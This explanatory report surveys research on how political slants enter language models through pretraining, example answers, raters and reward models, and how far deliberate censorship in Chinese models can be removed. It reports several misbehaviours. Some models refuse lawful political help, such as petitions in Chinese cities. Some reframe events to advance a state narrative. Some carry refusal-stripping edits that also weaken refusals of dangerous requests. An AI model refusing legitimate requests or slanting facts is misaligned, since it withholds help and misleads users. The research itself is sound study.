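The best-known early collection of this kind is Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers generated by an OpenAI model. Chen and colleagues mixed it into their slanted data as neutral material, but found that Llama 2 moved left even when they trained it on Alpaca alone. They suspect that Alpaca contains some political content. The shift is only weak evidence that Llama 2 picked up a slant from the OpenAI model, because Kamal and colleagues' models also moved left after training on film reviews. A fairer test would compare models trained on Alpaca with models trained on human answers to the same instructions.

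A slant may also pass between models in a form that no reader would notice. Graham and colleagues had Claude write the example answers for GPT-4.1 partly to avoid this, because earlier research had found that related models can pass on traits through hidden signals in their output. Reading the example answers is therefore a useful but incomplete check for slant.

### Who rates the answers

People's preferences matter in reward training, as well as their writing. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the raters are typically crowdworkers, and that companies also ask ordinary users to choose between two answers. A company that recruits raters for their price and availability may end up with a politically lopsided panel, even if it never asks them about politics.

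Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, measured how much the choice of raters matters. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts related to gender. Conservatives found the answers more emotionally aware and sensitive than liberals did, but the two groups didn't differ significantly on whether answers were toxic or helpful. They then fine-tuned models on equal amounts of feedback from each group. Models trained on liberals' ratings improved about 5 percentage points more in emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Emotional awareness isn't a measure of party politics, and agreement within each political group was low, so a few raters from each side wouldn't represent that side's views.

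The way a developer combines the ratings can hide such disagreements. If 55 of 100 raters prefer one answer and the developer records only the majority's choice, the reward model is trained as if that answer were the clear winner. With all the votes, it could in principle learn a gap of just 0.2 between the two answers' scores. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that in practice reward models score contested pairs about as far apart as pairs on which raters agree, even when trained on every individual rating. A narrow majority can therefore have almost as much influence as a near-unanimous one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that raters' working conditions could push their ratings in a common direction. It proposes a way to test for this but doesn't measure a political effect.

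The clearest evidence that raters' politics can change a model's politics comes from simulated raters. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) used survey answers from Democrats and Republicans to generate the simulated raters' preferences. For each model, they trained one copy on feedback that was 90 per cent Democratic and another on feedback that was 90 per cent Republican, then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. The two copies disagreed on 12 per cent of the questions for Mistral, 21 per cent for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS and 41 per cent for a small Qwen model.

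Some of this disagreement may be random, since the team didn't compare two copies trained on the same mix of feedback. But in all five runs for each model, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave more Democratic answers on average. The effect also depended on how intensively the team trained the models. With gentler settings, the Qwen and Mistral copies disagreed on fewer than 4 per cent of questions.

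A 90 to 10 split is extreme, but a company could drift towards one without hiring any raters, because users choose their chatbots. In an earlier experiment that Törnberg and colleagues describe, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok, and Democrats were more likely to pick Claude, even when correct answers earned them money. If each company trained on its own users' feedback, the models could diverge, attract even more one-sided audiences and then diverge further. The team simulated this cycle but hasn't observed it in the market. In a small test, drawing all the feedback from the general population instead cut disagreement between the copies from 32 to 4 per cent. Pooling feedback would keep the models similar, though they could still share a political lean.

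### Reward models that lean without partisan raters

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether training reward models on facts instead of opinions removes their slant, as it should if raters were the only source. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic in a similar style. Three publicly available reward models, all trained on general human preferences, gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

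The team then trained its own reward models, based on Pythia models of three sizes, to prefer true statements to false ones. It used four datasets, with material such as science questions and facts from Wikipedia. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the reward models gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores. Larger models usually leaned further left.

Political content in the training facts doesn't explain this lean. Fulay and colleagues found it in about 2 per cent of one collection and less than 1 per cent of the others, and removed it before training. Another possible explanation is that false statements share some feature of style with right-leaning ones, such as more frequent use of "not". To check, the team trained a very simple model that uses only short runs of words. It reproduced the lean for one collection, a set of basic facts written by language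 models, but not for the other three.

Another possible explanation is that the left-leaning statements are more often true. This is plausible for climate change, but the fact-trained models leaned left most strongly on labour unions, and science questions can hardly settle whether unions are good for workers. The same models preferred the right-leaning statements on the death penalty and taxation. Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open. Training more reward models on something unrelated to truth, such as spelling, would help show whether learning facts creates the lean or fails to remove an existing one.

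Christian and colleagues found evidence that reward models inherit biases, though not political ones, from the language models they are built on. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it begins with whatever that model has learned. The team compared how ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma, scored one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had tested two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preferences. The one built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

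The ten models showed the same pattern across 27 versions of this question. Those built on Llama ranked words about agency (individual goals and achievement) higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked words about communion (relationships with others) higher. The pattern reversed in another 27 versions that asked for the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect values. Neither agency nor communion corresponds to a political party. On a second list of moral words, scored as answers to the "greatest thing" questions, the Llama models ranked authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Psychologists generally associate care and fairness more with liberals and the other three more with conservatives, so the values each group ranked higher include some from both sides.

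To rule out differences in training, Christian and colleagues built new reward models from small Llama and Gemma models with identical preference data and settings. The gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. With around 100,000 preference pairs, the difference between Llama and Gemma largely disappeared. But a reward model built on Qwen, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did, still differed from the other two at that amount of data. Two publicly available reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs also still differed strongly, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve more of the original model.

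The new reward models started from chat versions of Llama and Gemma, so Meta's and Google's post-training could have caused the initial difference. The team therefore checked the versions with only pretraining and found the same split in their word probabilities. This supports the view that the difference came from pretraining, although later training may have strengthened it.

If political slants are inherited in the same way, a slant from pretraining can affect a chat model twice. It sets the base odds, such as the 3 to 1 in the rent-cap example, and it can enter the scores of a reward model built on the same or a similar base, like the extra 0.5 that raised those odds to 4.9 to 1. Fulay's results would fit this, since Pythia's training corpus had about two and a half left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. A direct test would be to train reward models on identical data from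 several bases, then score Fulay's political statements with them.

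## How to tell which stage a bias came from

Someone who tests only the finished chat model in the rent-cap example gets log-odds of 1.60 and can't tell how much of that came from the base model and how much from the reward. To separate the two, researchers have to measure the model before and after the stage they suspect, or change one stage while keeping the others fixed.

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
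|---|---|---|
| Compare a base model with the chat model built from it | Whether a measured slant changed in post-training | Which step changed it, or whether the base model had a slant that the test missed |
| Test copies saved along one training run | When the slant appeared | Whether the same step would have produced it from another starting point |
| Apply the same fine-tuning to different base models | How much depends on the base model and how much on the fine-tuning data | Which property of the base model matters |
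| Repeat pretraining with different data | Whether changing the corpus changes the slant | How large the effect is in models too expensive to train repeatedly |

### Seven base models and their chat versions

Bladon and Bent compared base and chat models from seven companies, all with 7 to 9 billion weights. They used their two-country scenes with all 28 pairings of eight countries, in English, French and Chinese. These are the log-odds of favouring China in English:

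| Family | Base model | Chat model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba, China) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu, China) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan, China) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI, China) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Mistral (France), Llama 3 and Gemma 4 (both US) | −0.73 to −0.15 | −2.77 to −0.96 | −2.04 to −0.72 |

Qwen's odds of favouring China were slightly below even in the base model and 18 to 1 after post-training, which multiplied them by about 21. The base model's score was not significantly different from neutral, even though Alibaba had pretrained it mainly on Chinese-language text. If models simply absorbed the national sympathies expressed in their pretraining text, the base model should have favoured China.

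Six of the seven model families moved towards the maker's side, though for the Western companies this only means that their models moved against China. Mistral's chat model favoured France only when the scenes were in French (+0.45), and scored −1.46 when they were in English.

Six out of seven families is weak evidence of a general pattern. If each family had an even chance of moving either way, a result at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125). A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032, but Qwen alone accounts for more than a third of the total movement. The Western base models also already leaned slightly against China, so their chat versions may have moved further in that direction for reasons unrelated to who made them.

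The count also depends on small details of measurement. Yi's chat model often begins its answer with an opening bracket, which takes probability away from the letters A and B. Before Bladon and Bent corrected for this, Yi seemed to have moved towards China like the other Chinese models. They also suspect that GLM's "base" model had already been trained on instruction-style data, since it behaved unlike the other six. Comparisons of base and chat models are reliable only if the developer has labelled the base model accurately.

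Other tests don't find that models side with their makers. *PowerBench* (2026) examined how 24 models handled requests that would shift power between countries, and found that American and Chinese models were biased in the same direction between the United States and China. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave two surveys of moral and social values to ten models from each country. All 20 answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and prompting in Chinese reduced this only slightly. Qwen's shift is therefore well measured in one model, but it remains uncertain whether models in general side with their makers.

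Even Qwen's result depends on whether the model reasons before it chooses. When Bladon and Bent let it write one or two sentences of reasoning first, its log-odds at the final letter fell to +0.84, and its choices split almost evenly. They also tested the system message "Answer as neutrally as possible regardless of countries involved." On the question of who acted more justifiably, this cut Qwen's preference for China from +3.09 to +1.37 (56 per cent). On who acted *less* justifiably, the score went from −3.11 to −1.99 (a 36 per cent cut). Bladon and Bent's statement that more than half of the preference survived is therefore true only of the second question.

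The one-line instruction to be neutral reduced Qwen's preference from odds of about 22 to 1 down to 4 to 1 on one question and 7 to 1 on the other. Some preference remained, so it is more than a default phrase that any instruction would replace. This doesn't show where it came from, because a preference from pretraining could persist just as well.

The effect of the prompt's language is harder to attribute to post-training. Five of the seven chat models became more favourable to China when the scenes were in Chinese, but all seven base models did too, by 0.06 to 0.81. On average, the chat models shifted only 0.20 more than the base models, which could easily be due to chance.

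### Watching a stance appear during training

Bladon and Bent couldn't tell which step of post-training had moved their models, and they recommend testing copies saved during the process. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Drifts* with four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models, saving a copy every 100 or 500 steps. They asked the copies 550 questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and had GPT-4o rate how supportive, neutral or opposed each answer was.

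Most of the change came early, while the models were learning from example answers. Training a small Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, and that share was close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca hardly changed its neutral share but raised its share of answers supporting immigration by 15 points. These shifts resemble the data, in which 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive. The stances were by-products of datasets compiled to teach models to follow instructions.

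Preference training on two popular datasets usually changed models' stances less, though one method raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally small changes to the data, because the better and worse answers in a pair mostly took the same stance. They then built 9,453 pairs whose answers took opposite sides. Direct preference optimisation on these pairs raised support for immigration by 53 points in a model that already leaned that way, while another method had almost no effect. How much a stage matters therefore depends on the data and method used, and a result from one training recipe may not hold for another.

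Their study starts from finished base models, so it can't show what pretraining contributed. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 model copies saved across all stages of training, but for social stereotypes, not political stances. They compared the probabilities a model gives to paired sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". In a small Olmo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7 per cent of pretraining, then stayed roughly level to the end of post-training. The preference also tended to be stronger for stereotypes whose words occurred together more often in the corpus.

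The team could test the effect of the corpus more directly because other researchers had released 25 small models that differ only in their pretraining data. Removing Reddit from one corpus brought the models' gender scores closer to even on two tests, but it moved their race scores in opposite directions on the same tests. Changing the corpus did change the models, but in ways a developer could hardly have predicted.

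Differences in measured bias can also come from chance. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models trained on the same data with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. Overall scores were similar, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19 points. Anyone who compares just two runs could mistake such a difference for the effect of a training stage.

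Stereotypes seem to come from pretraining and persist through later training. Ceron and colleagues also found that the Olmo 3 base model's political stances already closely matched those in its pretraining corpus across eight policy issues. This is hard to reconcile with evidence that base models hardly prefer one country to another until post-training.

### Countries and policies

Perhaps the two findings differ because they concern different subjects. The web contains many arguments for and against welfare spending, and a model can learn which side is more common. The web contains far less about who was right when an unnamed aircraft strayed across a border, so a base model may have little to draw on until someone trains it to judge such disputes.

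But some evidence contradicts the division between countries and policies. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) measured political bias with survey questions and found base models close to zero overall, while the chat versions were significantly further left in all three open-weight families it compared. The slant appeared only after post-training, as in Bladon and Bent's study, even though the questions were not about geopolitical disputes. Waight and colleagues provide evidence against the other half of the division, having made Llama 2 more favourable to the Chinese government by continuing its pretraining on state-scripted news.

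An overall score near zero can also hide strong positions on single issues. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. Models that looked moderate overall were often to the left of most Democrats on one topic and to the right of most Republicans on another, and these positions cancelled out in the overall score. Ceron and colleagues scored each policy issue separately, so they could find stances that an average would have hidden.

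### Views that a base model does not express when asked

A base model may also have leanings that it doesn't show in its answers. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) distinguishes latent bias, which a model acquires in pretraining, from observed bias, which appears in its answers. Bladon and Bent measured observed bias, and they accept that post-training may have created the preferences or only made existing ones visible to their test.

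Base models are awkward to question. According to *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), Llama and Olmo base models don't reply "yes" or "no" when researchers just ask them a political question. Adding examples of answered questions to the prompt let researchers compare the base models with their chat versions. The comparison showed that post-training had a small or moderate effect on most questions but reversed the direction of the bias on some, including one about stay-at-home parenting.

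Qwen's base model didn't have this difficulty, since it gave A and B a combined probability of 99.8 per cent. Bladon and Bent take this as a sign that its neutral score is real. However, a model can answer in the quiz's format without the story much affecting its choice, and a preference for one letter averages out to zero when the countries swap places. Adding a few scenes in which one country was plainly at fault would help test for this. If the base model couldn't pick the culprit in those scenes, its neutral score on the disputed ones would be weak evidence of neutrality.

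Unfinished sentences suit base models better than questions do, because pretraining teaches them to continue text. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 sentence openings to the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", but wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The chat model described the healthcare proposal neutrally and listed arguments on both sides about abortion. Averaging the base model's continuations could give a result near the centre, even though many of them were partisan.

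Tam also used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find the direction in the chat model's internal activity that best separates Republican from Democratic text. Along this direction, the base model's activity on the 84 openings had a standard deviation of 0.235, compared with 0.07 for the chat model. Tam concludes that post-training leaves the model's representation of partisanship in place but disconnects it from the answers. The base model's scores are hard to interpret, though, because the direction came from the chat model. As Tam acknowledges, measuring partisanship in the base model would require finding the direction again from that model's own activity.

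Post-training can apparently make a model both more neutral and more slanted. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), the share of neutral answers rose between the base and chat versions of all three models, from 3 to 22 per cent for Gemma, from 0 to 11 per cent for Llama and from 5 to 16 per cent for Qwen. Bladon and Bent's two-letter test had no neutral option, so a chat model that usually declines to take sides could do badly on it and still cause little trouble in ordinary use.

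### The same fine-tuning on different base models

Itzhak and colleagues tested for latent bias by swapping fine-tuning data between models, which they call cross-tuning. The logic is easiest to see with invented log-odds for some slant:

| | Fine-tuning data 1 | Fine-tuning data 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model X | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Base model Y | −0.9 | −1.3 |

Swapping the data changes the result by 0.4, while swapping the base model changes it by 2.4. So most of the difference between the finished models comes from the base models, whatever those models scored before fine-tuning.

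The real experiment used the base models OLMo and T5 and the fine-tuning datasets originally used with each. The team fine-tuned each model on each dataset, using three random seeds per combination, and measured 32 cognitive biases. These are non-political errors of judgement, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate".

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, the base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 +0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning datasets, most versions of OLMo still scored below zero and most versions of T5 still scored above it, so the direction of the bias depended mainly on the base model. A researcher who compared only the base and fine-tuned models would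 have concluded that fine-tuning created the bias in both models, because the base models had shown almost none.

Across all 32 biases, the finished models also resembled others with the same base model more than others with the same fine-tuning data. On a measure of how clearly models fall into groups, where 1 is perfect, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so the groups overlapped heavily. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, and those differences could explain the effect of the base model instead of the pretraining text. The team found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to OLMo and T5.

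If political biases behave in the same way, a neutral score from a base model is poor evidence that pretraining played no part. Researchers could test this for Qwen by cross-tuning, which would mean fine-tuning the Qwen and Llama base models on the same open dataset and then testing both with Bladon and Bent's scenes. If Qwen were clearly more favourable to China, part of its preference would have been latent in the base model. If the two models gave similar results, Alibaba's own post-training would become a more likely source, but the company hasn't described it in enough detail for others to repeat.

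### Fine-tuning that amplifies an existing slant

Post-training could also strengthen a leaning that is already visible. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, looked for this in factual predictions. They selected findings from leading economics and finance journals that supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would predict differently. For example, market supporters expect a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while supporters of intervention expect it to sustain employment. The published result matched the interventionist expectation in 507 cases and the market one in 371.

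Of 20 models, 17 predicted the results more accurately when the interventionist side was right. The team also tested the base versions of two Qwen 3 models, where the gap in accuracy was already 11.5 percentage points for the larger model and 9.9 for the smaller. Post-training widened the gap to 16.4 and 20.3 points in the chat versions, even though it made both models more accurate overall.

The same base models look neutral on the team's other measure, which is the number of wrong predictions that lean towards intervention minus the number that lean towards the market, divided by all errors. The larger base model scored −2.0 per cent and the smaller +1.9, while their chat versions scored +9.6 and +16.9. But a model can err towards intervention only in the 371 cases where the market side was right, and towards the market only in the other 507. Equal numbers of each error therefore mean that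 the model errs towards intervention at a higher rate. A researcher with only this measure could easily have concluded that the slant began in post-training.

The gap could exist without any political preference, because a model that had only learned what economics journals usually report would do better on the more common kind of result. About 58 per cent of these published results favoured the interventionist side, and the 20 models predicted that side about 60 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues are cautious for similar reasons, and suggest that pretraining, post-training and the published literature all contribute. Their comparison of base and chat models also covers only one company's models.

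Liu and colleagues ran their survey-answer experiment on three base models with five sequences of training methods. How much a model exaggerated the majority view depended more on the choice and order of methods than on the base model. Itzhak and colleagues found the reverse, probably because Liu's training data directly answered the test questions. General instruction data contain little about most contested questions, so what the base model already learned has more influence. Even in Liu's experiment, the effect was smaller on questions that the training data didn't cover.

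Amplification fits the Qwen 3 results and the Western models in Bladon and Bent's study, whose mild lean against China became stronger. It doesn't fit Qwen 2.5, because strengthening a score of −0.15 can't produce +2.91. Either Alibaba's post-training added a preference for China, or it brought out one that the test had missed in the base model.

Current evidence suggests that pretraining supplies many political leanings that are weak or unevenly expressed, and that post-training affects which of them appear in answers and how strongly. Post-training can also add new leanings. Bhatia and colleagues found that the same base model acquired different stances when trained on WildChat than when trained on Alpaca. How much each stage contributes probably varies with the model and the subject.

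### From stage to intention

Even a complete account of when a slant appeared would not explain why it did. Bladon and Bent say their data can't show whether a slant was a deliberate target or a side effect of training for something else, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Alibaba could have told its raters to favour China, but the raters' own preferences or copied example answers could also move a model from −0.15 to +2.91.

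A shift during post-training points to data and scoring that the developer chose, but it doesn't establish that the slant began there. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit values from the language models they are built on, so a slant that enters through the reward may come from another company's pretraining data. A slant from pretraining isn't necessarily accidental, as the TildeOpen team's political filter shows.

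Outsiders need documents or testimony to learn what a developer intended. Examples include instructions to raters, the prompt for a judge model, records of why the team chose a dataset, and statements by people involved. Musk's public complaint is evidence of the intent behind Grok's July 2025 prompt, and the published charter is evidence of the intent behind Apertus.

Documents alone can't establish which stage a bias came from. An instruction telling raters to favour China would prove that someone at the company wanted the slant, but the raters might have ignored it, or the base model might already have leaned that way. To find out whether the instruction had worked, researchers would have to compare models trained with and without those raters' scores.

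## Whether imposed bias can be removed and learned bias cannot

A common argument holds that people can take out a bias they put into a model, but not one that the model picked up from its training text. It has four premises:

1. A deliberate bias is an explicit constraint laid over a model that would otherwise lack it.
2. Someone can lift such a constraint without harming the rest of the model.
3. An incidental bias is spread through the weights.
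4. Nobody can take out what is spread through the weights.

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, rejects the idea behind the first half of this argument, that fine-tuning puts a thin, detachable filter on a neutral core. Lin argues that the core isn't neutral, because pretraining text already carries norms and omissions, and that there is no separate filter to remove, because fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge.

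Even if this objection is right, a change to shared weights could still be easy to reverse in practice. Political censorship in Chinese models is a good test case. Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI services offered to the public to "adhere to the core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. A company that trains its model to comply is deliberately biasing it. Many of these models have public weights, so outsiders have been able to try to remove the restrictions.

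### Removing a cause or pushing against it

A correction can either remove the cause of a slant or leave it in place and offset it with an opposing push. In the rent-cap example, the base model contributed +1.10 in log-odds towards "fair" and the reward added +0.50, for a total of +1.60. Repeating the reward training with a neutral reward would remove the 0.50 and leave 1.10. A system prompt that pushes by −1.60 would bring the total to zero, but the slant would return in full as soon as someone deleted the prompt.

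The offset looks better on this one test because it gives even odds, but it may do worse under other conditions. Suppose the slant is +1.60 in English and +2.40 in another language, and the prompt shifts it by −1.60 in both. Users of the other language would still get odds of 2.2 to 1.

### What Chinese models refuse

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. They wrote 216 political requests in sets of three that differed only in the cities and the word for the government. One version named Chinese cities, another named cities in a foreign democracy, and the last used invented towns. These are the shares that the models explicitly refused in English:

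| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models refused a petition in Beijing but helped with the same petition in Washington, which general caution can't explain. They also refused 59.7 per cent of requests to organise other people, compared with 32.6 per cent of requests that only expressed an opinion. The rate rose by about as much when the activity supported the government, from 23.6 to 53.7 per cent. Earlier research on Chinese social media found the same priority among censors, who tolerated a good deal of criticism but suppressed posts that could bring people together.

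The models were less selective than those censors, refusing 42 per cent of critical requests that involved no organising. But when Liu and colleagues asked them in Chinese to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising 95.2 per cent of the time.

These findings are consistent with a constraint imposed on a model that could behave otherwise. They don't prove that such a constraint exists, because the study can't separate the effects of regulation from other influences, and the American models showed weaker versions of both patterns.

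Comparing two related models gives more direct evidence. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made one of its reasoning models by further training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched both models for topics they refuse to discuss. Llama answered on every group of China-sensitive topics in the comparison, including Taiwan, human rights and censorship, while DeepSeek's version refused them all. DeepSeek's training therefore introduced the refusals. The researchers also found that DeepSeek's R1 could give detailed accounts of events it normally declined to discuss, so the training had hidden this knowledge without erasing it.

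Some of DeepSeek R1's censorship is in the company's website filters, which people can avoid by running the weights elsewhere. *Relative Bias* (2025) found that R1 gave slanted answers about China on the company's website, while the version hosted by Amazon didn't differ from other companies' models. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Naseh and colleagues in which R1's restrictions persisted across languages and passed to models trained on its answers, which a website filter can't explain. Lin concludes that the censorship is partly in the filters and partly in the weights, though the studies disagree about how much the weights contribute.

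The premise that deliberate bias is added on top of a model that lacks it is therefore literally true of the website filters. It is only loosely true of the refusals. A version of the model without them exists, but the same weights produce the refusals and everything else the model can do.

### Retraining DeepSeek R1

In 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a retrained version of R1 called R1 1776. According to *R1dacted* (2025), the company identified about 300 censored topics and put together 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. On the model page, Perplexity reports that it tested the model on more than 1,000 examples, with human and AI judges, and that the model performed about as well as the original in mathematics and reasoning. Lin describes attempts by other groups that also reduced political refusals and largely preserved benchmark results.

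Rager and colleagues searched the 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 for forbidden topics and found that it refused none of the China-sensitive ones. A compressed copy, which stored each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 to save memory, refused ten groups of topics. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, it answered, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question."

Perplexity's paying customers had been using this compressed copy. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the full version but deployed the compressed one, and the company fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

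Rounding may explain the relapse. Suppose a weight was 0.412 in DeepSeek's model and retraining moved it to 0.418. If compression rounds every weight to the nearest 0.02, both become 0.42 and the correction disappears. Nobody has shown that this happened in R1 1776, but if it did, Perplexity's retraining would have offset the refusals with many small changes and left their cause in place.

The premise that someone can remove a constraint without harming the rest of the model holds up fairly well for refusals, at least on benchmarks. Perplexity went further and called the result "unbiased", but its test measured how often the model evaded questions or sanitised answers, not which side the answers took.

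### What remained after the refusals had gone

Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, examined a model's answers about China once it no longer refuses. He compared Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with a copy that other people had edited to stop refusing. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and uses the constitution of the Republic of China (Taiwan's official name) as his reference for factual questions about Taiwan's status.

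The models judged pairs of statements, one consistent with that reference (or with the documented record of 1989) and one stating Beijing's position. A score of +1 means the model accepts only the statement on Taiwan's side, and −1 means it accepts only Beijing's. Ko asked everything in English, Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan) and Simplified Chinese (standard in mainland China). Each entry below gives the original model first and the edited one second.

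| Qwen, original → edited | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in 9 answers about 1989 | 7 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 9 → 0 |
| Score on the 1989 protests | +0.09 → +0.52 | −0.01 → +0.42 | +0.06 → +0.67 |
| Score on Taiwan's status | −0.07 → +0.20 | −0.36 → −0.15 | −0.15 → +0.20 |
| Probability of agreeing that "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China" | 0.92 → 0.77 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 0.90 → 0.80 |

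Besides stopping the refusals, the edit made the model clearly favour the true statement that the army fired on civilians in 1989 over its denial. The original model hardly distinguished between the two. Since the edit added no training data, the model must have learned that fact earlier.

However, the edited model still repeated Beijing's position on Taiwan, calling the island an inalienable or integral part of China in 115 of 243 open answers, down from 166. In some answers it also used official Chinese names for the events of 1989, such as "political turmoil", without attributing them.

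The size of the remaining slant depends partly on wording. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", the edited model's probability of agreeing that it belonged to the People's Republic of China fell from 0.80 to 0.09 in English, but in Simplified Chinese it was still 0.80.

Ko also tested Bolt, a model from the American company NVIDIA that had initially refused only one of 243 answers. It scored +0.58 on Taiwan's status in Traditional Chinese and +0.57 in English, but only +0.05 in Simplified Chinese. The Simplified version was converted character by character from the Traditional one. Similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea scored at least +0.94 in either script, so the model wasn't simply worse at reading Simplified Chinese.

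No Chinese regulator supervises NVIDIA, and an American company is unlikely to have wanted a slant that depends on whether the script is Simplified or Traditional. Web text is a plausible source of the slant. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese documents from a public training corpus, 14.5 per cent of the Simplified documents that mentioned Taiwan used terms typical of Beijing's framing, compared with 3.9 per cent of the Traditional ones. But NVIDIA also used training data generated by Chinese models, so the slant could have come from another company's post-training.

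Bolt was also edited, and the edited copy became more likely to agree with statements from either side, which complicates the idea that the edit is a harmless correction. In Traditional Chinese, its probability of agreeing that Taiwan is a country rose from 0.22 to 0.51, and its probability of answering yes to one question about whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic rose from 0.42 to 0.60. An early trial with one answer per question had suggested to Ko that the edit was exposing a hidden lean towards Beijing, but paired statements showed that the copy had mostly become more likely to agree in general. Edits of this kind also weaken refusals in general, including of dangerous requests, so they do far more than correct a political bias.

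A four-sentence system prompt raised the edited Qwen's scores on Taiwan's status to between +0.93 and +0.97 in all three versions, which the edit alone had failed to do. The prompt described the user as living in Taiwan, stated that the Republic of China is a sovereign state, and told the model to explain Beijing's claims without presenting them as fact. It only offsets the bias, since the weights are unchanged and every operator has to add the prompt again. The prompt also supplied the answers to many of the questions, so the result measures how well the model follows instructions, and Ko expects that a prompt asserting the opposite would work too.

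### Answers that reframe instead of refusing

When a model refuses to answer, users at least know that it is withholding something. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, studied answers without that warning. They showed politically sensitive pictures to nine models that can interpret images, seven from China and two from elsewhere, and in some trials named the subject in text instead. Half of the 21,708 trials were in Chinese and half in English. Claude Opus 4.7 judged each answer for refusal and, separately, for framing that advanced the Chinese government's narrative. GPT-5.5 repeated the judging, and three human experts checked a sample of 200.

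One answer called a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing a "military parade", and others called a detention facility a vocational training centre. A detector that searches for refusal phrases caught 73 per cent of explicit refusals, but only 4.6 per cent of answers that used this kind of framing.

The team tested four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models:

| Generation | Explicit refusal | State-aligned framing |
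|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Refusals roughly halved while framing became almost seven times as common, so counting only refusals would wrongly suggest that censorship had halved. Framing is also harder to remove. Someone correcting the bias can compare a refusal with an ordinary answer, but a reframed answer has the same form as an ordinary answer, and its slant is in its nouns and its choice of facts.

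The newer models also differ from the older ones in size and, in one case, design, so political training may not account for the whole change. The human experts often disagreed about framing, and their agreement score was 0.39, where 1 is perfect. Both AI judges missed more than half of the cases that most of the experts had marked, so the true rates may be higher.

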